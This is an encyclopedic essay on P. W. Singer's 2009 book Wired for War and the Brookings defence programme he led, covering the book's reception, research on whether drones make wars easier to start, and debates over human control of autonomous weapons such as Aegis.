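# P. W. Singer's Wired for War and the Brookings 21st Century Defense Initiative

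## The book, the Brookings programme and its readers

*Wired for War: The Robotics Revolution and Conflict in the 21st Century* is a book about robots in war by the American political scientist Peter Warren Singer. Penguin published it in January 2009, when Singer was directing the 21st Century Defense Initiative, a research programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Singer calls robotics the most important development in weapons since the atomic bomb. He argues that earlier inventions let soldiers shoot faster or farther, but robots also change who fights. He expects robots to make it easier to start wars and harder to assign responsibility for killing, and he thinks lawyers and politicians have barely noticed.

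An unmanned system is a military vehicle, aircraft or vessel with no person aboard, steered by a remote operator or by its own software. A drone is an unmanned aircraft. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire until a person approves. Under human supervision, the machine acts by itself, and a person can only watch and stop it. The threshold for war is the political damage and human losses that make leaders and voters hesitate to use force. The laws of war are the treaties and customs that govern fighting, including the duty to tell civilians from combatants.

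### Singer and the Initiative

Singer was born in 1974, studied at Princeton and took a doctorate in government at Harvard. His dissertation became *Corporate Warriors* (2003), about companies that sell military services. It came out less than six months after the invasion of Iraq and became the standard work on the subject, according to David Isenberg. Isenberg had written on contractors before Singer did, and his review of *Wired for War* appears on the Cato Institute's page for the book. *Children at War* (2005) dealt with child soldiers. *Wired for War*, on robots, was Singer's third book about a kind of fighter that did not fit the usual picture of a national army.

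The subject was odd for a think tank. At the book's launch on 26 January 2009, Singer said that many other institutions would have laughed him out of the room (Brookings Institution, *Wired for War*, 2009, transcript). He also said he had deliberately included the jokes and film references because scholars of war tend to write drily and for each other.

Robots were only part of the Initiative's work. In the Brookings Institution's *The Scouting Report Web Chat* in October 2009, the moderator listed Singer's three research subjects as the future of war, current US defence needs and future priorities, and the future of the US defence system. Singer also described a recent report on the Pentagon's energy use. He said that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would spare soldiers well over 6,000 convoy missions, which are among the most dangerous jobs in the field.

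The Initiative also gave a platform to serving officers and federal officials who were spending time at think tanks and universities. The Brookings Institution hosted their first annual research symposium under its name, with panels on irregular warfare, acquisition and logistics, alliances, and manpower. Singer introduced a later symposium, which covered topics including cyberspace and the sea, according to the Brookings Institution's *Defense Challenges and Future Opportunities*. The Initiative's most prominent guest on unmanned systems was Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy. He spoke in November 2009 at an event Singer moderated, the Brookings Institution's *The Future of Unmanned Naval Technologies* (2009), and returned in May 2011 with an update.

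On 12 March 2013 Brookings announced a larger body, the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence, with Singer as its founding director. The announcement, *Brookings Launches the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence (21CSI)* (2013), lists the Initiative among his previous projects. The centre had teams for defence policy, intelligence, arms control and cybersecurity, and career officers from every service spent a year in residence with the defence policy team. Singer later moved to New America, another Washington think tank. According to his website's *Full Site Text* (2026), he is now a strategist there, a professor of practice at Arizona State University and a partner in a company that writes fiction for military planners.

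The centre still had its 2013 name in August 2017. It had become the Center on Security, Strategy, and Technology by the time Brookings renamed it after Strobe Talbott, the institution's president from 2002 to 2017. The renaming accompanied a $15 million gift from the trustee Phil Knight to the foreign policy programme, according to the Brookings Institution's *Trustee Phil Knight donates $15 million to Brookings's Foreign Policy program*. Brookings was using the Talbott name by 2 October 2023, when it published *Brookings Appoints Colin H. Kahl as the Sydney Stein, Jr. Scholar*. The Talbott Center still hosts military fellows. It covers a much wider range of subjects than the Initiative did, from grand strategy and alliances to rebels and criminal networks, according to the Brookings Institution's *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology*.

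### How Singer worked

The idea for the book came from a robot on sale in a gadget shop. Singer (2011) recalled in *Waging War With Robots* that soon afterwards he sat through a major defence conference on revolutionary trends and never heard the words "robot" or "unmanned", although friends of his in the Air Force were already flying drones in combat. From 2005 to 2008 he travelled and interviewed drone pilots, their squadron commanders and their generals about what it was like to fight from thousands of miles away. He also spoke to engineers, politicians, journalists, human rights workers and science fiction writers, some of whom were quietly advising the Pentagon. He wanted to know, too, what insurgents thought of the machines sent against them.

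Interviews of this kind are a good way to show that something exists. One drone pilot's account of shooting at people for twelve hours and then driving home to talk about homework is enough to establish that a new experience of war had begun. Singer also asked the International Committee of the Red Cross what it was doing about the law on robots, and was told "Really nothing". One well-placed informant was nearly enough to answer that question.

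Singer's interviews are much weaker evidence of how common something is or what causes it. Many of the people he met worried that robots would make leaders more casual about force. Their comments show that the worry existed, but testing whether it was justified would require comparing decisions that leaders made with and without robots available. Some interviewees were also selling the robots, such as the executive who told Singer that military customers had swung overnight from not wanting them to being unable to do without them. Nobody can check some of the other claims, such as a Pentagon scientist's statement that $50,000 would be enough to shut down Manhattan, because Singer understandably left out the details.

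Forecasts have the same problem. Singer reported a survey that asked when a robot would match an infantryman in the field. Robotics scientists said around 2020, and officers who had worked with robots said around 2025. He told the launch audience that he did not know whether they were right. Both groups were wrong, as no army had such a machine by the end of 2025.

The book has two parts. In the first, "The Change We Are Creating", Singer covers the history of robots, how they work, the growth of computing power and the machines then being designed. In the second, "What Change Is Creating for Us", he turns to the consequences. He asks whether the United States could lose its lead, what terrorists might do with cheap drones, how the public relates to a war it watches in video clips, and how the laws of war apply, and he makes some proposals on this last question.

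### The machines he counted

The argument started from the rapid build-up of military robots in Iraq. Singer (2009) reports in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that the 2003 invasion force had no robots on the ground. There were 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 by the end of 2005 and about 12,000, of nearly two dozen types, by the end of 2008. He also reports that the US military had 5,331 drones by 2008, almost double its number of manned fighter planes.

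These figures are rough, but the number of robots clearly grew, and quickly. At the launch Singer spoke of 12,000 ground robots "in the inventory", while the article puts all of them in Iraq. One reviewer took from the book a figure of about 5,000 robots in Iraq by 2005, twice what the article gives.

What the machines could do is easier to misjudge. Most of the ground robots carried no weapon, and a soldier steered them by remote control. Three systems come up again and again in the book and in the arguments about it:

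- PackBot is a 42-pound tracked robot about the size of a lawn mower, with a camera and a gripper on an arm, which bomb-disposal teams drove up to roadside bombs so that they could take them apart from a distance.
- SWORDS is a small tracked vehicle with a mount for a machine gun, grenade launcher or rocket launcher, which a soldier aims and fires over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable.
- Predator is a 27-foot propeller plane that can stay up for about 24 hours, watching the ground through cameras and radar, and that can fire Hellfire missiles on the command of a crew who may be sitting in the United States.

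PackBot could drive itself back to where it had started, and Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flew most of its mission without a pilot steering it. The autonomy that existed in 2008 was in navigation, and none of these three machines was an autonomous weapon. The drone total also included aircraft of very different sizes. There were about 180 Predators in 2007, but the most widely used drone was the Raven, a four-pound aircraft that a soldier throws into the air to see over the next hill.

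Some soldiers armed robots themselves rather than wait for an armed model. One unit in Iraq strapped Claymore mines to its MARCBOTs, $5,000 inspection robots that look like toy trucks, and sent them into alleys where it suspected an ambush. Each detonation destroyed the robot. Singer thinks these were probably the first ground robots to wound or kill anyone.

### Military readers

The armed forces took to the book quickly. Singer's web page, *Reviews*, quotes praise from two service chiefs and a four-star Marine general, and from *Joint Forces Quarterly*, *Military Review* and the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. Singer selected the quotations, and they give a different impression when read alongside the originals.

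General James Mattis, who then ran NATO's command for military transformation and the US Joint Forces Command, was the discussant at the launch. Singer's page quotes him calling the book superb and, after an ellipsis, saying that it gives a sense of the complexity robots create. Both remarks are in the Brookings Institution transcript, but the ellipsis replaces most of a speech. Right after "superb", Mattis said that he got little chance to read and had "only skimmed" the book, though he meant to read it all.

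Mattis also disagreed with much of what an enthusiast might take from the book. He told the audience that the character of war changes but its nature does not, and that it was "a little silly" to think technology would solve the problem of war. He doubted that a robot could tell a man carrying explosives from one who had walked past some. Asked how robots would alter the size of a force, he said he expected them to add to the troops rather than replace them, at least in the near term. He valued the list of dilemmas and accepted that the machines were coming, but that falls short of agreeing that robots are the biggest change since the atomic bomb.

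There is less evidence about the other two commanders. Singer's page quotes Roughead calling the book "great work" that the Navy had been able to "spin off" from, and General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, calling it compelling. It gives no date or occasion for either quotation. Roughead's two visits to Brookings are better evidence that he took the subject seriously.

The fullest naval endorsement is *More than Three Laws of Robotics* (Jackson 2009), an essay in the *Naval War College Review*. John Edward Jackson, a retired Navy captain, thought the book's real strength was that it went beyond the technology into law and ethics, and he noted that Singer raises the question of who answers for a robot's mistake without trying to settle it. Singer's page quotes him accurately except that it harmlessly drops "futurists" from his list of people who must read the book. Jackson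 also reported that the Navy's reading programme had made the book a recommended supplemental selection, and that a new Naval War College course on unmanned systems used it as the required text. He managed the reading programme and developed the course himself, so these two selections and his review are not independent endorsements.

Other lists followed. Singer's website names the US Army and the Royal Air Force, and his page of praise adds the Australian navy and air force. The Naval Postgraduate School's account of a lecture he gave there in February 2011 adds the National Defense University. Being listed means that somebody in the service thought officers should know the subject, but it doesn't show how many people read the book or whether it changed what the service bought or did.

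### Two reviewers, one divided book

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wrote the most searching criticism, in *American Scientist* (2009). He admired Singer's earlier books but disliked the first 180 pages of *Wired for War*, in which he thought Singer acted as a "curbside barker" for the military robotics community. He found the style adolescent and the headings annoyingly cute. Singer spends a whole chapter arguing that science fiction writers predict better than professional analysts, a claim Gusterson called dubious.

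Singer's talks about the book support the complaint about hype. At the launch he said that computing power doubles roughly every two years, and that robots would therefore be a billion times more powerful in about 25 years. Doubling every two years gives a factor of only about 6,000 after 25 years, and reaching a billion would take about 60 years. In the October web chat he repeated the billion figure and attributed it to a scientist, so it seems he had passed on an impressive quotation without checking the arithmetic.

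Gusterson thought the book improved in its second half, where Singer asked farsighted questions that too few others were asking, above all about what happens to a democracy when machines do most of its killing and dying. He wanted senior Pentagon officials to be made to read the chapter on ethics and law.

Even there Gusterson found Singer too trusting. Singer repeats the Pentagon's assurance that a "pain ray", which heats the skin, does no permanent harm, although much of the research behind it was classified. He praises the Predator for watching the back of a house for a "bad guy" escaping as troops go in at the front. Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away knows that the person running is not a frightened civilian. He supported this with an estimate by David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus, that US drones in Pakistan had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians.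 Gusterson gave no basis for those figures, and they are weak evidence by themselves. But his question doesn't depend on them, because a camera that shows more of what a person is doing may still not show who he is.

Gusterson traced the credulity to Singer's choice of informants. He said Singer had talked to too few critics outside the military and its suppliers, and that the chapter on roboticists who refuse military money was the shortest in the book. He compared this to writing about the ethics of nuclear weapons without speaking to the scientists who campaigned against them. This is a little hard on Singer, who did speak to the Red Cross, human rights groups and people in Lebanon with a drone overhead. But outsiders are not necessarily opponents. In Singer's article on the laws of war, for example, Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch praises the restraint that Israeli drones made possible.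 Gusterson called the book "an insider's critique", which seems fair. He still gave Singer credit for getting to an important subject first.

Major Franklin Rosenblatt, a US Army lawyer, split the book in the same place but liked it far more, calling it a "masterpiece". He wrote that the two parts of *Wired for War* are so different that Singer could have published them separately. The first part's enthusiasm for gadgets amused him, but he thought the second part was much better, because there Singer becomes a thoughtful observer who is often uncomfortable with what he finds.

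Rosenblatt pointed out that many of the machines the military calls robots do not live up to the name, which is a real difficulty for a book that moves between remote-controlled bomb disposal and thinking machines. He accepted Singer's claim that the number of robots was doubling every nine months, but by Singer's own counts for Iraq, it was doubling closer to every fifteen months after 2005.

Rosenblatt wanted a guide to the legal problems that military lawyers would soon face, and for that purpose it matters little if a claim about a pain ray is too generous. Gusterson wanted to know whether the weapons worked as the Pentagon said they did, and Singer had mostly asked people with a reason to say they did. Both men considered the fear that robots will make it easier to go to war central to the book, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias also took up that fear in his review.

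## Whether robots make war easier to start and to fight

Singer's argument about the threshold for war starts from a theory about democracies. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who have a say in going to war will be slow to choose it, since they bear the burdens. Singer describes how this should work in *Robots at War*, a magazine version of part of the book. Soldiers and their families vote, and they don't want to risk their lives for a foolish policy. News coverage makes each death real to everyone else, and leaders hesitate to go to war because they know all this.

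Singer thinks most of these restraints on going to war had disappeared before robots arrived. In his 2012 New York Times essay *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, he notes that the United States has no draft, that fewer than 0.5 per cent of adults serve on active duty, and that Congress last declared war in 1942. During the Second World War 85 million Americans bought war bonds, but in the ten years before the essay they bought none, and the richest got a tax cut. Soldiers' deaths still mattered to voters. If machines take the soldiers' place, Singer expects voters to stop paying attention and leaders to stop trying to win them over.

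He also thinks new weapons make leaders overconfident. Companies oversell robots to governments, and a leader who believes them will expect an easy victory. A country with a technical lead may want to use it before rivals catch up. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, told Singer to expect "more Kosovos, less Iraqs". He meant more bombing campaigns like NATO's in 1999, which began without ground troops, and fewer invasions. Singer feared that Korb was too hopeful, because the promise of an easy war had helped draw the United States into Iraq. A former general added that robots would make it easier to continue a failing war.

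The argument contains several predictions. Robots might lead to more small strikes, more large wars or longer wars, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Pakistan and Libya

The 2012 essay noted that the United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, and that Congress had never voted for or against them. An adviser to President Obama called the decision to send a Navy SEAL team into Pakistan for 40 minutes the "gutsiest call" of any recent president, but Singer pointed out that few people discussed the decision to bomb the same country 300 times.

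The war in Libya was fought more openly. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must notify Congress of military operations within 48 hours and needs its authorisation to continue them beyond 60 days. When NATO's 2011 air war passed that deadline, the White House argued that the law did not apply, because the operation involved no American ground troops, no American casualties and no serious threat of any. From 23 April American drones carried out at least 146 strikes over six months, and they found targets for most of NATO's crewed jets. In June Libyan forces shot down an unmanned American helicopter, a Fire Scout, and according to Singer the story did not make the next day's newspapers.

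Singer had written that he supported most of the strikes but objected to presidents ordering them without a vote. Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?* (2012), a blog reply, nonetheless described his essay as a case against drones.

Libya is good evidence on one point, since American officials gave the lack of danger to Americans as a legal reason for not asking Congress. But the same reasoning would cover a crewed jet that the enemy had little chance of hitting. In Kosovo, Korb's own example, the United States fought without ground troops and used drones only to look for targets, so American leaders had found a way to fight with very few casualties before they had an armed drone.

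The Pakistan campaign is harder to interpret because the CIA ran it in secret, so Congress may have been silent as much because of the secrecy as because the aircraft carried no pilots. Having drones also did not determine how often the United States used them. The political scientists Walsh and Schulzke (2018) report in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that the United States had armed Predators from 2001 but never launched more than four strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008. There were about 36 in 2008, 122 in 2010 and 48 in 2012. Officials loosened the rules in 2008 to allow attacks on unidentified men who behaved like militants, then tightened them in 2012 as civilian deaths drew protests.

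Drones probably did make the campaign possible, though. In a February 2009 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Singer said that American troops could not have gone into those areas without a good number of them dying. It is hard to imagine a president sending them in 300 times.

In *Killer Robots*, his review of the book for The American Conservative, Matthew Yglesias accepted the argument that robots lower the threshold for war and added another reason. He wrote that soldiers' families and friends are a constituency for restraint and arms manufacturers are one for using force, so replacing soldiers with machines strengthens the manufacturers.

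Singer quotes the journalist Noah Shachtman, who worried that unmanned systems make the United States look like the Evil Empire in *Star Wars*. Yglesias replied that Pakistanis dislike Predator strikes because no country likes another country dropping bombs on it, and that human invaders are just as unwelcome as robots. He also thought that too many people in the book wanted a technical solution to a political or strategic problem. Robots had saved American lives in Iraq, he argued, but not invading would have saved far more.

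Yglesias seems right about Pakistan, but his reply does not refute the threshold argument. If people resent bombing whether or not a pilot is aboard, a weapon that makes bombing more frequent will cause more resentment. Singer did not believe in technical solutions either. When a *Washington Post* article proposed sending unmanned systems to stop the killing in Darfur, he answered that Darfur was too complex for a Predator to fix.

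### What voters will support

Walsh and Schulzke tested one step of the argument, that people back an attack more readily when no soldier can die in it. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 American adults an invented news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Some read that the United States planned to attack the camps with drones, some with crewed aircraft and some with paratroopers. Everyone then rated the plan on a seven-point scale.

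All three plans were popular. The odds that someone would give full support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones, and about the same for drones and crewed aircraft. A second sample of 1,202 people recruited online gave similar answers. People expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but they did not expect drones to be more successful or to kill fewer civilians. This fits Singer's view that drones appeal to people because they keep troops safe. However, the effect is small, and Walsh and Schulzke concluded that it would matter only when opinion was already closely divided.

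In another of their experiments, 1,000 people played the defense secretary and chose between possible attacks presented in pairs. The attacks differed in the weapon, the target, the purpose, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the opinion of foreign bodies. Both a high risk to civilians and a low chance of success put people off more than the use of ground troops did. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which support seemed to depend more on whether civilians would die than on whether American troops would.

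The most direct test concerned moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when you are protected from the consequences. Walsh and Schulzke told people about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. Half read that other ways to help, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, would probably work, and half read that they would probably fail. A good alternative reduced support for the plan by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, whether it involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. If drones made people careless about war, a good alternative should not have mattered to those who read about a drone strike.

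Even the small preference for drones over ground troops may not be real. People may imagine a different conflict when they read about a drone strike than when they read about a ground attack, since leaders tend to pick drones where soldiers would be in most danger. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told participants that the weather had dictated the choice of weapon. In three experiments that did this, support for drones and for ground troops did not differ.

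These results count against the idea that voters will approve almost any war if machines fight it. They also suggest that Singer put the turning point too late. Americans have lost so few pilots in recent decades that they already regard crewed bombing as safe, so removing the pilot changes little.

But we can learn much less about leaders from the experiments. Singer complained that nobody asked the voters about Pakistan, and a survey can't reproduce that because researchers describe the plan to people and ask their opinion. A president who expects no troops to die may not seek public support at all.

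### Nobody to rescue or avenge

Drones might also keep a crisis small. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before his rescue, and the story became a major media event. The loss of an American Predator over Bosnia that August attracted far less attention.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) found the same pattern in more dangerous confrontations. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The Russian case also suggests that leaders outside democracies treat the loss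 of a pilot differently from the loss of a machine.

Real cases differ in many ways besides whether a pilot was aboard, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, ran wargames in which only that varied. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to the same crisis. An invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

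None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The discussions help to explain the result. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said that the gloves were off. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia the bill, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to deter another attack, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

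The games compared the loss of a machine with the deaths of four crew members, so they could not show whether players would have responded differently if the crew had survived. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario and varied what happened to the pilot. Even when the pilot was rescued, the officers chose a stronger response than they did for the loss of a drone.

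This is fairly convincing evidence about how American officers respond to losing a drone. It doesn't show how elected leaders would respond, what would happen after a long series of losses, or how a country responds when a drone kills its people. If one side responds to losses with restraint, the other may also become bolder. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone.

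Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make leaders more willing to use force, but that the incidents that follow are less likely to grow into bigger conflicts. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an account of the book, he gives the example of the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured the pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone. But he doesn't claim that drones prevent war, and he warns that their low cost can tempt leaders into more confrontations.

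Korb's forecast of more Kosovos and fewer Iraqs seems to fit this evidence better than Singer's fear of more Iraqs. It is still unclear whether drones make states use force more often overall, as Singer argued. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft, but a leader who prefers a drone might have sent a crewed aircraft if no drone were available.

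To settle the question, researchers would need to know what leaders would have done without the drone. Singer is right if they would have done nothing, but if they would have sent a bomber, the drone only replaced one weapon with another. Records of the options officials considered would help, especially in disputes where they decided against force. It would also help to compare how often states used force before and after they acquired armed drones, with similar states that never acquired them as a control group.

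### Who has drones now

Singer's prediction that robots would spread has held up best. He told the Carnegie Council that 43 other countries were working on military robots, including Russia, China, Pakistan and Iran. He said that being first gave no lasting advantage, because the British and French were the first to use tanks but the Germans worked out how to use them better. Building an aircraft carrier takes a huge industry, whereas an amateur could build something much like the hand-thrown Raven drone for about $1,000.

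Singer already had examples of robots outside state control. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had flown four drones at Israel during their war. A private military company had offered to rent a drone to a group of American college students raising money for Darfur. Insurgents had captured an American ground robot and sent it back as a moving bomb.

In 2022 Lin-Greenberg wrote that more than 80 countries operated drones, and in November 2025 MIT News reported that about 100 had access to military drones. Comparing these figures with Singer's doesn't give a growth rate, because he counted countries that were developing any kind of military robot, and many countries buy their drones. The drones also differ widely in ability, and a $1,000 hand-thrown one can't do the work of a Predator. Still, military drones are clearly spreading, and both armies in the war between Russia and Ukraine now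 depend heavily on cheap ones.

Russia has also flown drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries usually try to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. Both sides seem to accept risks with drones that they avoid with piloted aircraft.

As drones spread, the danger may also move from soldiers to civilians. Walsh and Schulzke cite the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who argues that enemies who can no longer reach soldiers will attack people they can reach. They also cite Killmister, who thinks drones will push enemies towards terrorism. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has likewise argued that automation shifts violence towards civilians. Singer gave the example of Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square. He wrote that Predator strikes in Pakistan had drawn Shahzad into terrorism.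 One man's motives can't establish a pattern, and opinion surveys can't test the theory because it concerns what the enemy does. Researchers would have to follow armed groups over time to see whether they turned to civilian targets as soldiers withdrew from the fighting.

### The crews and the audience

Singer thought remote fighting would change the people who do it. When his grandfather went to war in the Pacific, the family did not know whether he would come back, whereas a Predator pilot in Nevada is home for dinner. One pilot told Singer about watching Americans die on the screen and then having to attend a parents' meeting at school.

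One young pilot said that killing from a distance was "like a video game", and Singer worried that people do things in games that they would never do face to face. But he also told the Carnegie Council that drone crews had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than many of the units in Iraq. Different people, or even the same person, could experience both detachment and trauma, but if the trauma is common, drone crews are hardly insulated from what they do.

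Singer gave no source for the statement about stress, and it is too vague to be worth much. "Many of the units" in Iraq could include units that seldom saw fighting. Long shifts and night work might also wear crews down even if they never fired a missile. The useful comparison would be with crews of ordinary combat aircraft, matched for age and workload and examined by the same methods.

Distance can affect commanders too. A four-star general told Singer that he had spent two hours watching live video of a single compound and then chosen the size of the bomb himself, which is normally a captain's job. The general saw this as taking personal responsibility, but Singer pointed out that no captain could do the general's work in the meantime.

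The public can also watch the fighting. By mid-2007 YouTube had more than 7,000 video clips of combat in Iraq, many of them from drones and other unmanned cameras. Soldiers called them "war porn". Someone sent Singer a clip of a Predator strike throwing bodies into the air, set to the pop song "I Just Want to Fly". He accepted that such footage could bring the war closer to people at home, but he thought it mostly let them see more while experiencing less. Some people clearly enjoyed the clips, but that doesn't show that watching made them keener on war. Walsh and Schulzke's experiments don't settle the question, because participants read about attacks without seeing any footage. Researchers could test it by showing some people video of a strike and giving others only a written account of the same strike.

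## Whether humans keep control of the decision to fire

The drone crews Singer interviewed still decided when to fire. When he asked officers and defence experts whether people always would, they tended to change the subject or answer in absolutes. "People will always want humans in the loop," said Eliot Cohen, a military historian who had served in George W. Bush's State Department. An Air Force captain wrote in his service's journal that machines would take some people out of danger, but that war would always need "intrepid souls to fling their bodies across the sky". Singer quotes both men in *In the Loop?* (2009), an essay based on the book, and thinks they are wrong.

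The journalist Noah Shachtman told Singer that officers repeated the phrase so often it sounded like brainwashing. But he also saw why they meant it: shooting things and blowing them up is what the military is good at, so nobody there is eager to hand the job to machines. Singer doesn't really dispute Cohen's remark about what people will want, but he argues that armies will give up control anyway, in small steps that each seem sensible at the time.

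### How the exceptions add up

Staffing creates some of the pressure to give robots more autonomy. Robots save manpower only if one person can supervise several of them. The US Army planned to have two soldiers supervise ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. Researchers found that operators performed about 50 per cent worse on average when flying two drones instead of one. Singer expects armies to respond by letting the machines do more by themselves. But an army could automate the flying without automating the firing, which would leave the operator free to study the target. Singer doesn't say which part of the operators' job suffered.

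Jamming threatens human control more directly. If a robot can't fire without permission, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the radio link. Officers told Singer that they disliked the idea of a robot firing by itself but would need an exception for one that had lost contact.

Some attacks also come too fast for anyone to approve a response. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a gun system called C-RAM shot down incoming rockets and mortar shells without a human command. Robot makers had built machines that could automatically find a sniper and point a laser at him, and an officer said such a machine could also shoot him. Shachtman thought people would mind this less than a robot that attacked first.

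Singer calls the result a slippery slope. Once machines have a good record, people trust them with more, until the human is only there in case something breaks. Human supervision would then replace a human in the loop. He also found signs that the Pentagon was preparing for this change. In 2006 one of its safety groups discussed letting armed machines destroy enemy weapons but not attack suspected fighters, and in 2007 the Army asked for proposals for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention". He told the Carnegie Council that he had come across four Pentagon research projects on armed autonomous systems.

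One of Singer's examples is weaker than it looks. Army research in 2004 found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response did much better than unarmed ones that had to call for someone else to shoot. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a gun from the benefit of not waiting for a human.

Singer also overstates how easily one use of autonomous weapons leads to another. An army that lets a gun shoot at mortar shells doesn't have to let it shoot at people. Autonomous anti-missile systems already protect warships, but as of August 2026 there was no known case of a fully autonomous weapon attacking human targets, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In the disaster Singer uses as his main example of lost control, people had to approve the shot.

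### Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis is a computer system that the US Navy introduced in the 1980s to defend ships against aircraft and missiles. Singer describes four modes:

- In Semi-Automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what.
- In Automatic Special mode, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to follow them.
- In Automatic mode, people receive the data but the system operates without them.
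- In Casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

The crew can override Aegis in any mode. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf with Aegis in Semi-Automatic, the mode with the least autonomy. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

In Singer's account, the airliner was flying at a steady course and speed and broadcasting a civilian signal. But Aegis, designed for fighting Soviet bombers over the open Atlantic, displayed it with an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the computer. The Navy trusted Aegis so much that the Vincennes, unlike other ships, could fire without asking senior officers in the fleet. Singer concludes that the humans had only a veto, which they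 were unwilling to use.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, blamed the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaked findings, described overwrought sailors who misread the radar data and passed faulty information to their captain, Will Rogers. The radar equipment had worked well, according to an ABC News report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first said publicly that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

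In Singer's version the crew believed a computer that was wrong, but in Fogarty's the computer was right and the crew misread it. The crew also had reasons unrelated to the computer's icon to expect a fighter. Iran had moved three F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats as the plane approached.

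The Navy had an interest in clearing an important and controversial weapon, and the official response suggests that the equipment was partly to blame. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the crew's mistakes did not come from negligence, and nobody was disciplined. But he also promised to modify the devices that displayed critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The radar could have measured the plane's height correctly and still displayed it in a way that a frightened sailor would misread.

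The missiles needed Rogers's order to fire, so "veto" is the wrong word for his role. A veto would mean that the machine fires unless somebody stops it. Still, Crowe's defence of Rogers supports Singer's argument a little. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe says that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. Rogers was apparently going to fire unless someone showed him that the plane was harmless, so in practice his approval had become something like a veto. But fear of an attack could have caused that, even if he did not place too much trust in a computer.

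The Patriot missile system is a better example of a machine's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes that the system had classified as Iraqi rockets, and the crews had only seconds to decide. Singer doesn't say whether the batteries would have fired if the crews had done nothing, so it isn't clear whether the crews failed to stop the system or agreed with its classification.

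### Two forecasts

Singer expected computers to improve so fast that humans would struggle to keep up. He forecast a billionfold increase in computing power, which would have required it to double about every ten months rather than every two years. But a weapon needs far less computing power than that to pick a target. The small computers that Ukrainian investigators have found in Russian self-targeting drones cost a few hundred dollars.

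The other forecast came from the US Joint Forces Command, which suggested in 2005 that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. Singer enjoyed the title of its report, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, because officials kept promising that humans would stay in the loop.

Twenty years later, drones were common in Ukraine but did not normally choose their own targets. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a news site's summary of New York Times reporting, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target an operator had already chosen. The forecast was therefore too early, unless "autonomous" includes a drone that flies only the last part of an attack by itself.

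### Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia strike

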